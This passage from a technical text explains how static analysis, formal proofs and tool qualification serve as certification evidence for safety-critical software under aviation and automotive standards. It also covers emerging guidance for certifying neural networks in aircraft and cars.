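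Numerical errors are another target. According to Zombori and colleagues, infinities and NaN most often come from the loss function, which measures the network's error during training, or from training that goes out of control. A common loss function takes the logarithm of p, the probability the network gives the correct label. If p is about 10⁻⁴⁸, single precision rounds it to 0, the logarithm becomes minus infinity, and the next update can turn the weights into NaN.

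Range analysis can detect this without training the network. It finds that p lies in [0, 1], which includes 0, and raises an alarm at the logarithm. If the programmer replaces any p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰, the range becomes [10⁻¹⁰, 1] and the alarm disappears. The research tool DEBAR applies range analysis to networks written with the TensorFlow library.

Where Python runs in the vehicle itself, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering a rewrite in a language with better verification tools. openpilot's control loop is still in Python, but comma.ai wrote the panda's safety checks, which limit the loop's commands, in C.

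## Static analysis as evidence for certification

Suppose a carmaker claims that its steering software cannot crash, and offers as evidence an Astrée report with no open alarms. A certifier, who may work for a regulator or as an independent assessor, has to judge how far the report supports the claim. A safety case sets out the steps in between. A fragment might look like this:

```
CLAIM     The steering software cannot crash.

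  1. It has no run-time errors.
     because   a sound analyser examined all the code
     evidence  Astrée report on version 4.2, no open alarms
               written reasons for dismissing 7 alarms as false
     assuming  the measured angle is a number from -720 to 720
               all callbacks run on one thread
               compiler and processor match the settings

  2. It never runs out of stack memory.
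     evidence  stack analysis of the compiled program

  3. It never hangs or misses a deadline.
     evidence  execution-time and response-time bounds
```

Parts 2 and 3 are included because "cannot crash" is a broader claim than "has no run-time errors". For example, an infinite loop in the date code froze Zune players without ever dividing by zero or accessing an array out of bounds.

The certifier looks for weak points in each line of the report. If the carmaker ships version 4.3, the report describes a different program. The assumption about the angle needs its own evidence, such as a check in the sensor driver that rejects NaN. The decision to dismiss the seven alarms depends on an engineer's judgement. A launch file could also put the callbacks on several threads after the analysis.

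Even a flawless version of this fragment supports only the first row of the next table.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The steering software cannot crash | none beyond the fragment |
| It computes the angle its specification requires | proofs of contracts, or tests |
| The car follows the planned path | a model of the car, its tyres and its delays |
| The car steers safely | evidence that the planned path is safe on real roads |

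After the first row, the argument no longer supports the claim that the car steers safely, because a program that always turned the wheels fully left could pass every check in the fragment.

### Credit for conventional code

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, lists objectives but doesn't explain why meeting them makes software safe enough. NASA's Explicate '78 project, documented in a US Federal Aviation Administration report, wrote out the safety case that the standard implies.

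The standard sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision, and level A adds tests showing that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself. In the repaired date loop, the single test with day 800 would satisfy the coverage requirement at level C. At levels A and B, the testers would have to explain why the inner condition is never false, which might lead them to the bug.

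Static analysis can earn credit towards several objectives. *Obtaining DO-178C Certification Credits by Static Program Analysis* lists coding guidelines (such as MISRA-style rules), stack use, deadlines, run-time errors and data races. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, lets proofs replace some tests. It accepts theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, but the applicant has to justify that the method is sound, which rules out ordinary bug finders. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes this soundness requirement.

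A proof executes nothing, so there is no coverage to measure. If proofs replace the tests of individual functions, DO-333 requires four other checks:

- The proofs cover each requirement in full.
- The set of requirements is complete.
- No result depends on data that it shouldn't depend on.
- The program contains no code without a purpose.

The contract for the drone's integrator shows why the second check matters. A function that never changes `I` satisfies both of the contract's guarantees, but the drone would never correct its drift. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary, because a proof about source code establishes little about the processor.

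Airbus has used formal verification in developing avionics software since 2001, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. DO-333 did not exist yet, so Airbus had to show that the results met the objectives of the earlier DO-178B. On some A380 programs, proofs of individual functions replaced unit tests. This is the clearest case of a regulator accepting aircraft whose makers relied on such evidence. Cofer and Miller later applied all three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system, as an example for other companies rather than a complete certification.

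For cars, the corresponding standard is ISO 26262, which grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious. At all four levels, its 2018 edition highly recommends static code analysis and recommends abstract interpretation. It recommends formal verification only at C and D. Unlike DO-333, it doesn't list conditions under which a proof replaces tests. It highly recommends requirements-based tests at every level. A carmaker can still propose a different mix of methods, but it has to provide its own justification.

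### Why the tool needs evidence too

Later tests may catch a mistake that a compiler fails to warn about, but if developers have dropped those tests and an analyser wrongly reports "no run-time errors", nothing else will catch the error. A companion standard, DO-330, therefore requires developers to qualify tools that do verification work nobody repeats. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, describes the aim of qualification as assurance that the tool does the job as well as a person would.

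Qualifying an analyser typically means stating which errors it should find, running it on programs that contain those errors, and recording its known bugs and the settings that are safe to use. At levels A and B, DO-330 is stricter if the tool's result justifies skipping some other check. Under ISO 26262, the qualification needed depends on whether a fault in the tool could let an error into the car and how likely someone is to notice. An analyser that replaces tests probably needs qualification, but a rule checker that runs alongside full testing may not.

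Formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, so NASA commissioned trial runs between 2014 and 2016. Contractors simulated the qualification of CodeHawk, an abstract interpreter, and of two model checkers, Java PathFinder and Kind 2.

A tool may not need qualification if something else checks all its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes this view of AI-based tools in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026). On that principle, a language model that proposes loop invariants may not need qualification, but the verifier that checks them does. If the verifier produces proof certificates, a small program that checks those certificates could be qualified instead of the much larger verifier.

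### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a camera-based perception system can fail to detect a cyclist in low sun without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, and reduce the risk from those they find. They then have to show that the hazardous situations they have not found are rare enough, mostly through simulation, road tests and monitoring after release.

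A closed-loop proof can help testers decide which triggering conditions to look for, although code analysis can't discover those conditions. If the proof shows that the car stays in its lane as long as perception is accurate to 0.2 m, testers can search for conditions that cause larger errors.

ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional standard published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers set safety requirements for the learned component and for its training and test data, verify the component against them, monitor it in use, and connect all this in an assurance argument. This process takes the place of reviewing handwritten code, which a learned component does not have. Formal verification can supply evidence for the argument, alongside testing and simulation, but the document does not specify when a proof about a neural network is enough.

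### What aviation asks of a network

Structural coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. Processing one image executes every line of the loop that computes a layer, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage. Reviewers also can't trace a weight to a requirement.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which shifts attention to the data, the training process and the trained network's measured behaviour. The details are in the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The paper is guidance for early applicants and not yet a rule. An applicant first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network has to work. Some of the later checks are:

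| Question | Evidence | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluation cover the conditions of use? | performance results for all pairs of domain parameters | none specified |
| Does the network cope with adverse conditions? | tests with fog, snow, adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the domain | "promising", but so far limited to local evaluations |
| Did conversion for the aircraft's computer preserve its properties? | comparison with the trained network, within stated tolerances | expected to be necessary, or a similarly specialised method |

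Covering only pairs of parameters keeps the first task manageable. With ten parameters, such as visibility and sun angle, and five ranges for each, there are 45 pairs of parameters and 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations to cover, compared with almost ten million combinations of all ten. However, covering only pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

The last row is a problem because software verifiers can't yet handle even small complete networks. EASA also notes that existing hardware guidance doesn't account for graphics processors.

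A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a standard with a similar approach, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only networks trained in advance on labelled data. The draft requires data quality checks, performance thresholds and a controlled development process, and the outline doesn't single out formal analysis. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft pays too much attention to the process and too little to the finished network. The FAA wants measurable properties, including how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, which a network verifier can bound.

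None of this was final in early December 2026. The first ballot on the SAE side drew about 1,800 comments, and the June 2026 publication date passed without publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026, with a report on use cases to follow in June 2027. EASA's first proposed rules on AI closed for comments in March, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present.

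### Approvals and trials so far

The most concrete example involving a learned component is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a calculation that takes more computing power, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The FAA approved an "issue paper" that sets out how Collins can show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the evidence consists of a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results, but they don't mention formal proof.

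The function is also level D, the lowest level with any software objectives, and DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, even for ordinary code. The trial therefore shows that a regulator will accept a network in a minor role, but it leaves open what would replace structural coverage in a critical one.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

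Formal methods have had a larger role in research projects. In 2023, EASA and Collins used them on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance on the ground. They obtained evidence about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and concluded that the tools needed to scale better. Verification tools have since performed well on Collins' remaining-life networks in the 2026 competition. In a study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues built a safety argument for a learning-based system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. They did this to test the method, and the system has not been approved.

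### The dispute over proof at design time

Sifakis and Harel's preference for simulation and testing reflects a broader doubt, shared with Assaf Marron, that proof at design time is enough for autonomous systems. Such a proof needs a model of the system's surroundings and a precise requirement for each situation, neither of which is available for a city street.

Those who think some networks are ready for certification start with much smaller problems. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) argue that simulations can't guarantee that the network is right in every encounter, because they cover only a finite number. Their method uses a verifier to bound the network's output, then computes every way an encounter can unfold if the aircraft stay within assumed limits of motion. It can include pilot delay and sensor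 error. When they relaxed the limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe, and they showed how to modify the controller to restore the guarantee.

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) applies a similar idea to networks that approximate a known function of a few inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and proves a bound on the error in each. If the correct value in one region lies between 9.8 and 10.2, and a verifier proves that the network's output lies between 9.9 and 10.3, the error is at most 0.5 anywhere in the region, including at untested inputs. A statistical bound would hold only with a stated level of confidence. If the maximum allowed error is 0.4, the method adds data and tries smaller regions. Clavière reports success on one avionics function at Collins.

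Even a formal proof requires someone to decide which inputs it should cover. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu criticises the common practice of taking the range of each input separately. If altitude runs from 0 to 12,000 m and air temperature from −60 to 45 °C, the verifier may return a counterexample at 12,000 m and 45 °C, a combination no aircraft will meet. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the recorded data instead, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. This removes many meaningless counterexamples, but the proof does not cover real flight conditions that fall outside the hull.

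*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that a verifier needs the network's weights, which a manufacturer may not get if it buys the network from a supplier. The paper's other objection, that verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, is weaker. It is out of date as a general limit, as the VGG16 queries in the 2026 competition show.

The doubt concerns whole vehicles in traffic, so the two sides' only real disagreement is about how far proofs about individual parts can support an argument about the whole vehicle. The steering example suggests that the gaps lie between the parts, in assumptions about sensors and roads.

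EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and the first issue of ED-324 goes no higher than level C. Collision avoidance software on airliners is typically level B, so a neural network for that job would be too critical for the new guidance, even though network verification has some of its strongest results in collision avoidance.
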